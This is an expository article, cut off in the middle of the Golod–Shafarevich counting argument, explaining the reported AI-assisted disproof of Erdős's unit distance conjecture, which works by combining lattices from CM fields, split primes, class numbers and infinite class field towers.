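Erdős's 1946 paper also asked for D(n), the smallest number of different distances that n points can have. Evenly spaced points on a line have n − 1 different distances, while the square grid has at most a constant times n/√(log n), because few whole numbers are sums of two squares. Erdős conjectured that the grid is essentially the best arrangement here too. His lower bound on D(n) was only about √n, and he wrote in the paper that he had tried for many years to improve his result.

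An upper bound on U(n) gives a lower bound on D(n). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points, and no distance can occur more than U(n) times, so

D(n) ≥ n(n − 1)/(2U(n)).

The bound of n^(4/3) on unit distances therefore gives at least a constant times n^(2/3) different distances. Leo Moser had already proved that much by other means in 1952. *The Number of Different Distances Determined by n Points in the Plane* (Chung, 1984) says that no one improved on his bound for 30 years, and raises the exponent to 5/7. Chung, Szemerédi and Trotter later combined techniques for unit distances with techniques for points and lines to reach n^(4/5) divided by a power of log n. In 2010 Larry Guth and Nets Katz nearly solved the problem of different distances by proving that D(n) is at least a constant times n/log n.

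Their proof counts the ways to choose points p, q, r and s so that the distance from p to q equals the distance from r to s. Some rotation or shift of the plane then moves p to r and q to s. Because three numbers describe such a motion, György Elekes and Micha Sharir could turn the count into a problem about three-dimensional space. Guth and Katz showed that there are at most a constant times n³ log n such choices. If n points have D different distances among them, there are at least about n⁴/D such choices, so D must be at least a constant times n/log n.

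This does little to limit how often a single distance can occur. A distance shared by U pairs accounts for 4U² of the choices, so the Guth–Katz bound allows U to be as large as a constant times n^(3/2) × √(log n), which is weaker than the bound Erdős had in 1946. A set can also have many different distances and still have one that occurs very often, since adding scattered points creates new distances without removing any unit distances.

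### Why most experts believed the conjecture

If Erdős's unit distance conjecture had been true, D(n) would have been at least n^(1−o(1)). Guth and Katz proved this consequence, and more, without using the conjecture. W. T. Gowers recalls in Alon and colleagues that he took Guth and Katz's success as a sign that someone would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too, and that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Proving a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture somewhat more likely, but this consequence would also hold if U(n) were much larger than Erdős thought.

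The lack of a better construction was another reason to believe the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, writes in the same paper that Erdős consistently believed it and was no doubt encouraged as decades passed and no one improved on his grid. Bloom also thinks that most people working on the problem were trying to prove the upper bound. If so, the decades without a counterexample were weaker evidence for the conjecture than they seemed, because few people had seriously looked for one. Some had considered number fields but given up.

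Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, also mentions the theorem on typical norms as a reason for the belief. But the square grid already exceeds the typical limit, so the theorem does not show how far the Euclidean norm exceeds it. Near-linear bounds were also known for special sets. Furedi (1990), in *The Maximum Number of Unit Distances in a Convex n-gon*, proved that the corners of a convex polygon have at most a constant times n log n unit distances. The square grid is far from such a set, since most of its points lie inside its outline.

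Even so, experts did not think a proof was near. In *Erdős's Unit Distance Problem* (2016), Szemerédi wrote that "we still do not seem to be close to a satisfactory answer".

### Erdős's prizes and the "Top 10" list

Erdős dated the conjecture to 1946, according to *Problem #90*, its entry in the Erdős Problems catalogue. He first offered money in 1982. Bloom describes this offer as $300 for a proof or disproof of the bound n^(1+o(1)), while the catalogue entry mentions only a proof. The entry also lists offers of $250 in two other papers from the 1980s.

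In a 1990 paper, Erdős wrote that the bound would be "very difficult to prove" if true. Bloom suggests that he may have been allowing for the possibility that he had missed a construction, as he had with other problems. By 1995 the prize was $500, which Erdős said he would pay for either a proof or a disproof. Bloom therefore counts the model's result as solving a $500 problem.

On 16 April 2026, Bloom included the unit distance problem in a blog post with the partly joking title "Top 10 Erdős Problems". AI systems had recently solved several much easier problems from the catalogue, and some people had concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. To counter this view, Bloom chose problems that mathematicians had studied for decades. The unit distance problem was his only choice from discrete geometry. He had also considered the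 distinct distances problem, but Guth and Katz had almost completely solved it. Bloom expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually, but not as soon as five weeks later, when OpenAI announced the disproof.

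## From a lattice in many dimensions to points in the plane

OpenAI's disproof has a geometric half and an arithmetic half. The geometric half turns a lattice in many dimensions into a set of points in the plane. This set has many unit distances if the lattice contains enough vectors of a certain kind, and the arithmetic half finds lattices that do. Alon and colleagues state the geometric half as one lemma and prove it in a few lines by comparing volumes.

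In the lemma, every point is a list of f complex numbers, so the space has 2f real dimensions. We call a lattice vector special if all f of its coordinates have absolute value 1. Adding a special vector to a lattice point gives another lattice point and moves every coordinate by a distance of 1. If we keep only the first coordinate of each point, we get two points in the plane that are one unit apart.

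A lattice has infinitely many points, so the construction keeps only those in a bounded window, where every coordinate has absolute value at most R. The window is a disc of radius R when f = 1, and a product of f such discs, called a polydisc, when f is larger. If all the coordinates of a point have absolute value at most R − 1, adding a special vector cannot take the point out of the window. Each of these inner points therefore has at least as many partners in the window as there are special vectors.

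### Why the obvious lattice fails

The map to the plane must not merge points. Without this requirement, a good lattice would be easy to find. In a square grid with spacing 1/5, twelve steps have length 1. The product of f copies of this grid is a lattice whose points are lists of f grid points. Every list of f unit steps is a special vector, so there are 12^f of them. But keeping only the first coordinate merges points that differ only in the other coordinates. This leaves the original grid, where each point has just 12 partners.

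We could instead rotate each copy by a different angle and add up the f coordinates. For most choices of angles, no two points merge, but a step has length 1 in the plane only if it is a unit step in one copy and zero in the others. Only 12f steps meet this condition. Since the number of points n grows exponentially with f, this gives only about n log n unit distances, like the construction from copies of a triangle.

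The lemma therefore assumes that no two lattice points have the same first coordinate. This assumption is the reason for using number fields.

### Counting the pairs and the points

Three numbers describe the lattice:

- u measures how many special vectors there are, per complex dimension. The lattice has at least u^f of them.
- δ measures the spacing. Every lattice vector other than 0 has at least one coordinate with absolute value δ or more, where δ is at most 1.
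- v measures how sparse the lattice is for its spacing. The covolume is the volume of space per lattice point, and v is the f-th root of the covolume, divided by δ².

For copies of the grid with spacing 1/5, u is 12 and δ is 1/5. Each grid point accounts for an area of 1/25, so v is 1.

The lower bound on the number of pairs requires many lattice points in the inner part of the window. The lattice may have too few points there, so the proof allows it to be shifted. The average number of lattice points in a region, taken over all shifts, is exactly the region's volume divided by the lattice's covolume, so at least one shift gives at least that many points. For example, a disc of radius 1 contains an average of 25π, or about 78.5, points of a square grid with spacing 1/5. Some position of the grid therefore puts at least 79 points in the disc.

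The inner part of the window has volume (π(R − 1)²)^f, and the covolume is (vδ²)^f. The lemma takes R to be at least 2, so R − 1 is at least R/2, and some shift puts at least (πR²/(4vδ²))^f lattice points in the inner part. Each has at least u^f partners. Since this counts each pair at most twice, twice the number of unit distances is at least

(uπR²/(4vδ²))^f.

The spacing limits the number of points in the whole window. Draw a polydisc of radius δ/2 around each of them. No two of these overlap, because their centres are at least δ apart in some coordinate. They all fit inside a polydisc of radius R + δ/2, which is at most 3R/2. Dividing the volume of a polydisc of radius 3R/2 by that of a polydisc of radius δ/2 shows that the window contains at most

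(9R²/δ²)^f

points. These estimates hold for every shift, and shifting the lattice does not change the differences between its points, so the points still land in different places in the plane.

### The condition on u and v

The lower bound for the pairs exceeds the upper bound for the points if uπR²/(4vδ²) is greater than 9R²/δ². Both R² and δ² cancel, and the condition becomes

u > 36v/π.

Suppose that lattices with the same u, v and δ exist for arbitrarily large f, and that they satisfy this condition. The number of unit distances then grows exponentially with f, which forces the number of points to grow without limit too. The exponent is at least the logarithm of the first bound divided by the logarithm of the second. Since f appears as a factor in both logarithms, it cancels, leaving

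1 + log(uπ/(36v))/log(9R²/δ²).

The smallest window the lemma allows, R = 2, gives the largest value:

1 + log(uπ/(36v))/log(36/δ²).

This is a fixed number greater than 1, which is what a disproof of the conjecture needs.

The spacing δ affects how far the exponent is above 1, but not whether it is. With u = 100 and v = 2, for example, the condition holds because 36v/π is about 22.9. The exponent is then 1.085 if δ is 1/1,000, and 1.003 if δ is 10^−100. Alon and colleagues point out that this matters for the proof, since their special vectors require a δ so small that 1/δ is much larger than u.

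A short step in a large square grid leads from almost every point to another point of the grid, but in many dimensions a special vector takes many points out of the window, because nearly all of the window's volume lies close to its edge. With R = 2, the inner part makes up only 1/4^f of the volume, which is less than 10^−60 for f = 100. The argument still works because the number of special vectors also grows exponentially, fast enough to outweigh this loss.

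The factor 36/π comes from the short proof, which estimates the pairs and the points separately. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, which presents the model's original argument, compares them directly. For each special vector, it counts the points that stay in the window when moved by that vector. In each coordinate, these points lie in the overlap of two discs of radius R whose centres are one unit apart. The overlap covers a share ρ of each disc, about 69% for R = 2, 94% for R = 10 and more than 99% for R = 100. Averaged over all shifts, there are at least (uρ)^f times as many ordered pairs as points, so some shift has at least this ratio. A large enough window brings ρ as close to 1 as needed, so any fixed u above 1 is enough. Sawin's sharper version of the lemma makes the same direct comparison.

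### All the embeddings at once

An embedding of a number field places it inside the complex numbers in a way that preserves addition and multiplication. The embedding must send √5 to a number whose square is 5, so √5 can go to √5 or −√5. Likewise, i can go to i or −i. The field Q(i, √5) consists of the numbers a + bi with a and b in Q(√5). It has degree 4 and four embeddings, one for each combination of signs.

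Changing the sign of i only reflects the image across the horizontal axis, so the four embeddings form two mirror pairs. Taking one embedding from each pair gives every number in the field two complex coordinates. More generally, a field of degree 2f with no real embeddings gives each number f complex coordinates, and its ring of integers becomes a lattice in the space used in the lemma.

No two different numbers share a first coordinate. If they did, the embedding would send their nonzero difference to 0. But a nonzero number x has an inverse 1/x in the field, and the images of x and 1/x multiply to 1, so the image of x cannot be 0. The f coordinates of a point are all images of one number, so any one of them determines the rest. This prevents the merging that ruins the copies of the grid.

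The spacing also follows from multiplication, because the product of all the images of a nonzero integer of the field is a nonzero whole number. At least one image therefore has absolute value 1 or more, so the ring of integers has δ = 1. For example, the images of √5 − 2 are √5 − 2 and −√5 − 2, whose product is −1.

But the ring of integers contains far too few special vectors. Kronecker proved that the only integers of the field with absolute value 1 in every embedding are roots of unity, such as 1, −1, i and −i. The other special vectors have denominators, so the construction divides the integers of the field by a fixed whole number D, and δ becomes 1/D.

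### CM fields

In most number fields, a number can have absolute value 1 in one embedding and a different absolute value in another. For example, the polynomial x⁴ − x³ − x² − x + 1 has two roots on the unit circle, at about −0.651 ± 0.759i, and two real roots, at about 1.722 and 0.581. Let x be a root, and embed the field it generates in the plane so that x lies on the unit circle. The powers of x then all have absolute value 1 and give infinitely many unit steps in the plane. However, another embedding sends x to about 1.722 and x¹⁰ to about 229, so steps by higher powers soon lead out of any bounded window.

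CM (complex multiplication) fields do not have this problem. A CM field is a number field with no real embeddings, obtained by adding one square root to a field whose embeddings are all real. The fields in the disproof have the form L(i), where every embedding of L is real. For example, Q(i, √5) has this form with L = Q(√5).

A number x in L(i) has the form a + bi, with a and b in L. Each embedding sends a and b to real numbers and i to i or −i, so the squared absolute value of x in that embedding is the image of a² + b². If x has absolute value 1 in one embedding, then that embedding sends a² + b² to 1. It also sends 1 to 1, and it sends different numbers to different images, so a² + b² = 1 in L. Therefore x has absolute value 1 in every embedding.

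Take the number 1 + √5 + i and divide it by its mirror image, 1 + √5 − i. The result is

(15 + 4√5 + (10√5 − 6)i)/29.

Its first coordinate is about 0.826 + 0.564i. Replacing √5 by −√5 gives its second coordinate, about 0.209 − 0.978i. Both coordinates lie on the unit circle, so this number is a special vector in the lattice with D = 29. The arithmetic half of the proof produces exponentially many such quotients by choosing between mirror-image factors of split primes.

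### The root discriminant

The discriminant of a number field is a whole number that measures how sparsely the field's integers lie. For a field of degree 2f with no real embeddings, the covolume of the ring of integers is the square root of the discriminant's absolute value, divided by 2^f. The root discriminant is the 2f-th root of that absolute value, so we can use it to compare fields of different degrees. For example, Q(i) has discriminant −4 and root discriminant 2, while Q(i, √5) has discriminant 400 and root discriminant 400^(1/4), about 4.5.

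The f-th root of the covolume is therefore half the root discriminant. Dividing the integers of the field by D divides both this quantity and δ² by D², so their ratio v is half the root discriminant for every D. The condition u > 36v/π then means that u must exceed about 5.73 times the root discriminant.

Adding more square roots to Q(i) easily produces fields of high degree, but their root discriminants grow quickly.

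| Field | Degree | f | Root discriminant | u must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(i) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11.5 |
| Q(i, √5) | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 25.6 |
| Q(i, √5, √13) | 8 | 4 | 16.1 | 92.4 |
| Q(i, √5, √13, √17) | 16 | 8 | 66.5 | 381 |
| Q(i, √5, √13, √17, √29) | 32 | 16 | 358 | 2,051 |

If the root discriminant grows without limit, u must grow too. Increasing u requires putting more primes, or higher powers of the same primes, into D. That makes δ smaller, and log(36/δ²) grows faster than log u, so the exponent falls back towards 1. If the root discriminant stays bounded, u, v and δ can all stay fixed while f grows. Fields with this property come from work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s.

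OpenAI's version of the geometric argument needs only u > 1, a condition that does not involve v. The proof still needs a bounded root discriminant, because the arithmetic half can guarantee fewer special vectors as the root discriminant grows.

*A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, describes a construction with weaker control of the root discriminant, found with the help of the AI model Mythos. It uses fields generated by i and the square roots of many primes, whose root discriminant grows slowly enough to give n^(1 + c/log log log n) unit distances for some constant c > 0. For large n this is more than Erdős's grid gives, but the exponent still tends to 1.

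### Why one field is not enough

The grid with spacing 1/5 satisfies the lemma's condition, since u = 12 is greater than 36/π ≈ 11.5. With R = 2, the formula gives an exponent of about 1.007. This does not contradict Erdős's conjecture, because the estimate applies only to one window with at most 900 points. Enlarging the window adds points but no special vectors, so each point still has at most 12 partners, and the exponent tends to 1.

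To give each point more partners without changing the field, one has to increase D, which is in effect what Erdős did with Q(i). A rough count, adapted from *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, shows why other fields do no better. Suppose that t primes, each of size about T, split completely in a field of degree 2f. Their factors form ft mirror pairs, so there are 2^(ft) ways to choose one factor from each pair. If all these choices gave actual numbers, there would be 2^(ft) steps whose length in every coordinate is the square root of the product of the t primes. A window of about that radius contains roughly T^(ft) integers of the field. The number of steps is therefore about

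n^(log 2/log T).

f and t have dropped out, so only the size of the primes matters. If the field is fixed, n can grow only if t does. There are only finitely many primes below any given size, so T must grow too, and log T is about log log n. This gives Erdős's bound again, with the same constant log 2. If the primes are fixed and the degree grows instead, T does not change, and the number of steps is a fixed power of n.

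This count leaves out the root discriminant and the failure of unique factorisation. For primes near 5 it would give an exponent of 1.43, above the proven upper bound of 4/3, so these two effects must lower the exponent substantially when the primes are small.

Will Sawin explains in Alon and colleagues why this made the construction hard to find. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another CM field and let the window grow. In every number field, the number of prime ideals of norm below X is about X/log X, where the norm measures an ideal's size, so for large windows every field gives the same leading term as Q(i). If fields of higher degree had given slightly better bounds, someone might have thought of letting the degree tend to infinity. Since they do not, there was no apparent reason to try a sequence of fields.

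Jacob Tsimerman writes in the same paper that he briefly looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but such arguments are hard to control and often fail. Arul Shankar describes the new step as a reversal of Erdős's method, in which the primes stay fixed and the field varies. He adds that number theorists often vary the field in this way, but much less often let its degree increase.

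The limit on sums of two squares in a fixed field no longer applies when the degree of the field grows. For a suitable sequence of fields L whose embeddings are all real, there is a single value of D for which the number of ways to write 4D² as x² + y², with x and y integers of L, grows exponentially with the degree.

An older theorem shows that the fixed-field approach could not have worked with any arrangement of the points. *Using the subspace theorem to bound unit distances* (Schwartz 2012) bounds the number of unit distances in terms of the rank of the unit steps between points. The rank is the number of independent steps needed to generate all of them by multiplication and division, ignoring roots of unity. For every ε > 0 there is a constant c > 0 such that, once n is large, unit steps of rank below c log n account for at most n^(1+ε) unit distances among any n points.

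If there were more unit distances than this bound allows, very many routes of k unit steps would join some pair of points. The steps in each of these routes add up to the same complex number, the difference between the two points. The subspace theorem, a result about equations in number theory, limits how many such sums there can be when the rank is low.

Schwartz showed that the steps in Erdős's grid have rank at most 16 log n/log log n, which is eventually below c log n for any constant c > 0. The same bound holds, with a different constant, for any fixed CM field if D is at most a fixed power of n, because D then has too few prime factors to give a higher rank. Solymosi (2026), in *One Arithmetic Gadget, Two Problems*, calculated that unit steps of the kind used in the disproof have rank proportional to log n. A single split prime can supply up to f independent steps, and log n is proportional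 to f.

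## Finding many numbers of absolute value one

The geometric half of the disproof requires exponentially many special vectors, which the arithmetic half constructs from the factors of split primes. Alon and colleagues prove the lemma behind this construction in one short paragraph. The main difficulty is that a prime's factors in a large field are usually ideals rather than numbers.

### How the choices multiply

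The Gaussian factors of 5 give the point (3 + 4i)/5 on the unit circle, and those of 13 give (5 + 12i)/13. To use both primes at once, we multiply one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 and divide the product by its complex conjugate.

| Product of the chosen factors | Product divided by its mirror image |
|---|---|
| (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i | (−33 + 56i)/65 |
| (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i | (63 − 16i)/65 |
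| (2 − i)(3 + 2i) = 8 + i | (63 + 16i)/65 |
| (2 − i)(3 − 2i) = 4 − 7i | (−33 − 56i)/65 |

As in Erdős's grid, each additional prime doubles the number of choices, and k factors from one pair allow k + 1 choices. For example, two factors of 5 give the three numbers (−7 + 24i)/25, 1 and (−7 − 24i)/25.

Sawin gives an intuitive reason to expect such numbers in other CM fields too. The squared absolute value of a number x, which is x times its mirror image, lies in a smaller field with half the degree and so, loosely speaking, fewer elements. Many different x can therefore have the same squared absolute value. For example, 4 + 7i and 8 + i both have squared absolute value 65. The ratio of any two numbers with the same squared absolute value has absolute value 1.

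In Q(i), every new pair of factors requires a new prime, which also enters the denominator. In a field of higher degree, the same prime can give more pairs. For example, 29 factors as (5 + 2i)(5 − 2i) in Q(i), which gives one pair. In Q(i, √5), it factors as (1 + √5 + i)(1 + √5 − i)(1 − √5 + i)(1 − √5 − i). Taking the mirror image changes only the sign of i, so these four factors form two pairs. The four ways to choose one factor from each pair give (21 ± 20i)/29 and (−11 ± 12√5 i)/29, which is twice as many results as in Q(i) with the same denominator.

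### Ideals and their classes

Factorisation is unique in Q(i, √5), but it fails in many other fields. A small example is Q(√−5), whose integers are the numbers a + b√−5 with a and b whole numbers. There,

21 = 3 × 7 = (4 + √−5)(4 − √−5) = (1 + 2√−5)(1 − 2√−5),

and none of these six factors breaks up any further.

An ideal is a set of integers of the field that contains the sum of any two of its members and the product of any member with any integer of the field. A principal ideal, written (α), consists of all multiples of a single number α. The product of two ideals consists of all products of a member of one with a member of the other, and all sums of these products.

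Let P be the set of all a + b√−5, with a and b integers, for which a − b is a multiple of 3, and let P′ be its mirror image, for which a + b is a multiple of 3. The product of P and P′ is (3), but neither ideal is principal. P contains one in every three integers of the field, so a generator of P would have squared absolute value 3, but a² + 5b² is never 3. Likewise, (7) is the product of two non-principal ideals, R and R′. The three factorisations of 21 group the same four prime ideals in different ways: PP′ × RR′, PR × P′R′ and PR′ × P′R.

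Two ideals belong to the same class if multiplying one by a number of the field gives the other. The number of classes, called the class number h, is always finite, and it equals 1 exactly when factorisation is unique. Q(√−5) has class number 2. The principal ideals form one class, and all other ideals, including P and P′, form the second.

The ratio of two ideals in the same class always comes from a number, even if neither ideal does. For P and P′, that number is (2 − √−5)/3, which has absolute value 1.

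### Sorting products into classes

Take s pairs of mirror-image prime ideals in a CM field, P₁ and P₁′, P₂ and P₂′, and so on, all different from one another. The proof of the lemma then has four steps:

1. From each pair take k factors, using Pⱼ some number aⱼ of times and Pⱼ′ the other k − aⱼ times, and multiply all of them together. Each aⱼ can be anything from 0 to k, so there are (k + 1)^s products. They are all different, because ideals factorise uniquely.
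2. Sort the products into the h classes. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least (k + 1)^s/h of them.
3. Choose one product B in that class. For every product A in the class, the ratio A/B comes from some number α of the field.
4. Divide α by its mirror image α′. The quotient has absolute value 1, and because the field is CM, this holds in every embedding.

The last step is necessary because α itself may not lie on the unit circle. Any product A, multiplied by its mirror image, contains every Pⱼ and every Pⱼ′ exactly k times. The same is true of B, so these factors cancel in αα′. This makes αα′ a unit, which is an integer of the field whose inverse is also an integer. In Q(√−5) the only positive unit is 1, so (2 − √−5)/3 was already on the circle. In a field that contains √5, αα′ could instead be (3 + √5)/2, but α/α′ has absolute value 1 whatever the unit is.

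Sorting into classes can lose a large share of the products. The field Q(√−23) has class number 3, and both 2 and 3 split in it. With k = 1 there are four products. Two are principal, and the other two classes contain one each. The method therefore gives two numbers, where unique factorisation would have given four. One of the two is 1, which comes from dividing B by itself.

### Different numbers with a common denominator

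Different products A give different quotients α/α′, even though many numbers generate the same ideal, since multiplying α by a unit changes α but not (α). If B contains Pⱼ exactly bⱼ times, then (α) contains Pⱼ with exponent aⱼ − bⱼ and Pⱼ′ with exponent bⱼ − aⱼ. Dividing α by α′ doubles both exponents, so Pⱼ has exponent 2(aⱼ − bⱼ) in α/α′. These exponents determine every aⱼ, and therefore A.

These exponents all lie between −2k and 2k, which also limits the denominators. If every pair comes from one prime p that splits completely, each Pⱼ and each Pⱼ′ appears once in the factorization of p. Multiplying α/α′ by p^(2k) then removes all the negative exponents, so all the numbers have the common denominator D = p^(2k). If the pairs come from several such primes, D is the product of their powers p^(2k). In either case D does not depend on the degree of the field, so the spacing 1/D in the window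 argument stays the same as the degree grows.

### Split primes against the class number

If the class number h is larger than (k + 1)^s, the lemma guarantees only the number 1. The number of choices from the split primes, (k + 1)^s, must therefore grow faster than h.

If p splits completely in a CM field of degree 2f, it has f pairs of factors, and the lemma gives at least (k + 1)^f/h numbers of absolute value one. The count per complex dimension, called u in the geometric half, is therefore at least (k + 1)/h^(1/f). This bound is useful only if h grows at most exponentially with f.

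Alon and colleagues use the bound

h ≤ |discriminant|,

which holds for fields of degree 4 or more. They take it from a 1989 paper by Armand Borel and Gopal Prasad, a reference that ChatGPT helped them find. If r is the root discriminant, then |discriminant| = r^(2f), so h^(1/f) is at most r². The bound can be far from the truth. Q(i, √5), for example, has discriminant 400 and class number 1. But the proof would work with any fixed power of the discriminant.

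OpenAI's paper derives a similar bound from a theorem of Minkowski, which implies that every ideal class contains an ideal of fairly small norm. If the root discriminant is bounded, this norm is at most exponential in the degree. The number of ideals up to that norm is also at most exponential in the degree, and so is the number of classes, since each class contains at least one of these ideals.

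The geometric half requires u to exceed about 5.73r. Since u is at least (k + 1)/r², it is enough that

k + 1 > 5.73r³.

If r stays below 100, for instance, a k of about 5.73 million is enough for fields of every degree. The denominator p^(2k) then has millions of digits, so the final exponent is very slightly above 1.

OpenAI's proof sets k = 1 and uses t primes that all split completely, so 2^t replaces k + 1. For r below 100, 23 primes would meet the same condition, because 2^23 is about 8.4 million. This can give a much smaller denominator, but it requires fields in which all 23 primes split while r stays small. Sawin instead reduces the loss by sorting with the relative class number, which is smaller than h.

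### Units instead of prime factors

Using units would avoid the class number, since units are already elements of the field, not ideals. But in a CM field the only units of absolute value one are roots of unity, and in other fields such units can be large in some embeddings.

OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning contains two objections to using units. Units do not automatically have absolute value 1, and a fixed field has too few of them. The number of units up to size L grows only like a power of log L, while the number of points in the window grows like a power of L.

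*Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gets a partial result from units by letting the degree d increase. It uses fields with both real and complex embeddings and pairs of integers a and b with a² + b² = 4. A real embedding sends (a/2, b/2) to a point on the unit circle. In the complex embeddings a and b can be large, so the window's radius must grow, and the paper sets it to d². The number of unit steps is then about (log d)^(d/4), apart from factors exponential in d, while the number of points is about d^(4d). This gives n^(1 + c log log log n/log log n) unit distances for some constant c > 0, which is more than Erdős's grid has and refutes the stronger bound n^(1 + C/log log n) that Erdős sometimes conjectured. But the exponent still tends to 1, so the result does not refute the bound n^(1+o(1)).

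### The argument of Ellenberg and Venkatesh

Number theorists had already combined small split primes with ideal classes for a different purpose. In *Reflection principles and bounds for class group torsion* (2007), Ellenberg and Venkatesh wanted to bound the size of the ℓ-torsion of the class group for a fixed whole number ℓ. The ℓ-torsion consists of the classes whose ℓ-th power is the class of principal ideals. Conjecturally, among fields of a fixed degree, the number of these classes grows more slowly than any positive power of the discriminant.

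In *Ellenberg–Venkatesh notes*, Harrison works through the argument for the fields Q(√−N). Let P and R be prime ideals dividing two different small split primes p and q, and let P′ and R′ be their conjugates. If the classes of P and R differ only by ℓ-torsion, then P^ℓ/R^ℓ is generated by a number in the field. Multiplying that number by q^ℓ gives an integer of the field with ideal P^ℓR′^ℓ and squared absolute value p^ℓq^ℓ. If p^ℓq^ℓ is less than N/4, this integer must be an ordinary whole number, because every other integer of the field lies at least √N/2 from the real axis. This is a contradiction, because P and P′ divide a whole number equally often, but only P divides this one. So if there are M split primes this small, the prime ideals chosen for them lie in classes that differ by more than ℓ-torsion, and the ℓ-torsion contains at most h/M of the h ideal classes.

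For ℓ = 3, Ellenberg and Venkatesh obtained a bound of |D|^(1/3+ε) for quadratic fields of discriminant D. The best previous exponent was about 0.44, and bounding by the size of the whole class group gives 1/2. According to the survey *Counting problems* (2022), their criterion underlies most of the significant recent progress on the problem. Ellenberg and Venkatesh credit the idea of using small split primes to Kannan Soundararajan and, independently, Philippe Michel, and they cite earlier uses by Boyd and Kisilevsky and by Madan and Madden.

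The torsion bound and the disproof both compare products of split prime ideals, and in both, two products in the same class give a number with a limited denominator. Ellenberg explains in *Points of low height on P1 over number fields* that the torsion bound works because a field has many small ideals but no small principal ones. Two products in the same class would give a number too small to exist, so the products must all lie in different classes. The disproof instead uses far more products than classes, so some products must share a class, and each such match gives another unit step.

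The torsion bound and the disproof also differ in which sizes matter. Alon and colleagues note that the torsion bound depends on the precise size of the denominator, whereas the disproof only needs the denominator to stay fixed. Ellenberg and Venkatesh also keep the degree fixed while the discriminant grows, and their constants may depend on the degree in any way. In the disproof the degree tends to infinity, so losing a constant factor in each dimension causes an exponential loss that the split primes must offset.

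## An infinite tower of number fields, and the proof put together

The proof still needs number fields whose degrees grow without limit while their root discriminants stay bounded, with one fixed prime splitting completely in all of them. Alon and colleagues find such fields with only real embeddings in a class field tower. This is a rising sequence of number fields in which little or no new ramification appears. Adding i to each field gives the CM fields.

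### Ramification

A prime ramifies in a number field if one of its prime ideal factors occurs more than once. For example, 2 ramifies in Q(i), where it equals −i(1 + i)², and 5 ramifies in Q(√5), where it equals (√5)². The primes that ramify in a field are exactly those that divide its discriminant.

If each prime factor of q occurs e times, and e is not a multiple of q, then q contributes a factor of q^(1 − 1/e) to the root discriminant. In Q(√5), the prime 5 has e = 2 and contributes √5, or about 2.24. The contribution is always less than q, however large e is. The root discriminants are therefore bounded in a tower where only a few fixed primes ramify, all in this way.

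If e is a multiple of q, the contribution can be much larger. For example, the field generated by the roots of unity of order 2^m has degree 2^(m−1), and 2 is the only prime that ramifies in it, but its root discriminant equals its degree, which grows without limit as m increases. To avoid this, Alon and colleagues use fields L whose degree is a power of 2 and in which 2 does not ramify. Every ramified prime q is then odd and e is a power of 2, so q does not divide e.

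Only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 may ramify in L, so its root discriminant is less than their product, 255,255. Adding i at most doubles the root discriminant, so it stays below 510,510 for every CM field in the construction.

### Does the tower end?

The first fields in the tower come from square roots of whole numbers. If m has no repeated prime factor, 2 ramifies in Q(√m) unless m leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Keeping 2 unramified therefore allows √5, √13, √17, √21 and √33, but not √3, √7 or √11. It also allows √77, but the field generated by √21 and √33 already contains it, since √77 = √21 × √33/3. Together, √5, √13, √17, √21 and √33 generate a field of degree 32 with root discriminant √255,255, or about 505.

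Extending the tower further requires square roots of numbers already in it. For example, √(17 + 4√17) generates a field of degree 4 in which only 17 ramifies. In this field, 17 has e = 4 and contributes 17^(3/4), about 8.4, compared with 4.1 in Q(√17). But most square roots make a new prime ramify, and the suitable ones might eventually run out.

Some towers end. Adding i to Q(√−5) gives Q(i, √5) without adding ramification, and both fields have root discriminant √20. Every number field has a largest extension that adds no ramification and has a commutative group of symmetries over the original field. The degree of this extension is the original field's class number, which is 2 for Q(√−5). Taking this extension repeatedly gives the original kind of class field tower, which ends if it reaches a field with class number 1, such as Q(i, √5).

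In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that such towers can go on forever. One example starts from Q(√−30030), whose discriminant has six different prime factors. The fields in its tower can all have the same root discriminant, about 347, while their degrees grow without limit.

### From fields to groups

Golod and Shafarevich turned the question into one about groups. A symmetry of a number field rearranges its numbers while preserving addition and multiplication, and these symmetries form the field's Galois group. In Q(√5, √13), a symmetry can change the sign of √5, √13, both or neither, so the Galois group has four elements.

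We can restrict the tower to fields that have as many symmetries as their degree. The symmetries of all these fields fit together into one group G, the Galois group of the tower. If G is infinite, the tower contains fields of arbitrarily high degree.

One can describe a group by generators and relations. Every element is a product of generators and their inverses, and the relations are equations between generators from which all the others follow. The group of Q(√5, √13) has two generators, the sign changes a and b, and three relations: a² = 1, b² = 1 and ab = ba. Without ab = ba the group would be infinite, because the products a, ab, aba, abab and so on would all be different. (In an infinite Galois group, limits of products count as well.)

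The group G of the tower with six ramified primes has five generators, one for each of √5, √13, √17, √21 and √33. Shafarevich's bounds for such groups show that G needs no more relations than generators, so it has at most five relations.

### The Golod–Shafarevich theorem

The theorem applies to groups whose finite quotients all have sizes that are powers of the same prime, which is 2 for G. Let d be the smallest number of elements that generate such a group. If d is at least 1 and d²/4 or fewer relations are enough to describe the group, then the group is infinite. Sawin credits this form of the theorem to refinements by Gaschütz and Vinberg.

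A group with many generators therefore needs far more relations than generators to be finite. For example, five sign changes need 15 relations, five to make each one its own inverse and ten to make each pair commute. By the theorem, any finite group of this kind with five generators must have at least seven relations.

The proof works by counting words, whose letters come from the generators of the group. We write each generator as 1 + x, where x is a new letter, and calculate with the coefficients 0 and 1, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The order of the letters matters, so five letters give 5 words of length one, 25 of length two and 125 of length three. Each relation in the group becomes an equation between words, and if no generator is superfluous, the shortest words in that equation have at least two letters.

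In the simplest case, there are six relations and all the words in them have exactly two letters. Let a(n) be the number of independent words of n letters that remain. Adding a letter to the words of n − 1 letters gives 5a(n−1) words, and each relation removes at most a(n−2) of them. Therefore

a(n) ≥ 5a(n−1) − 6a(n−2).

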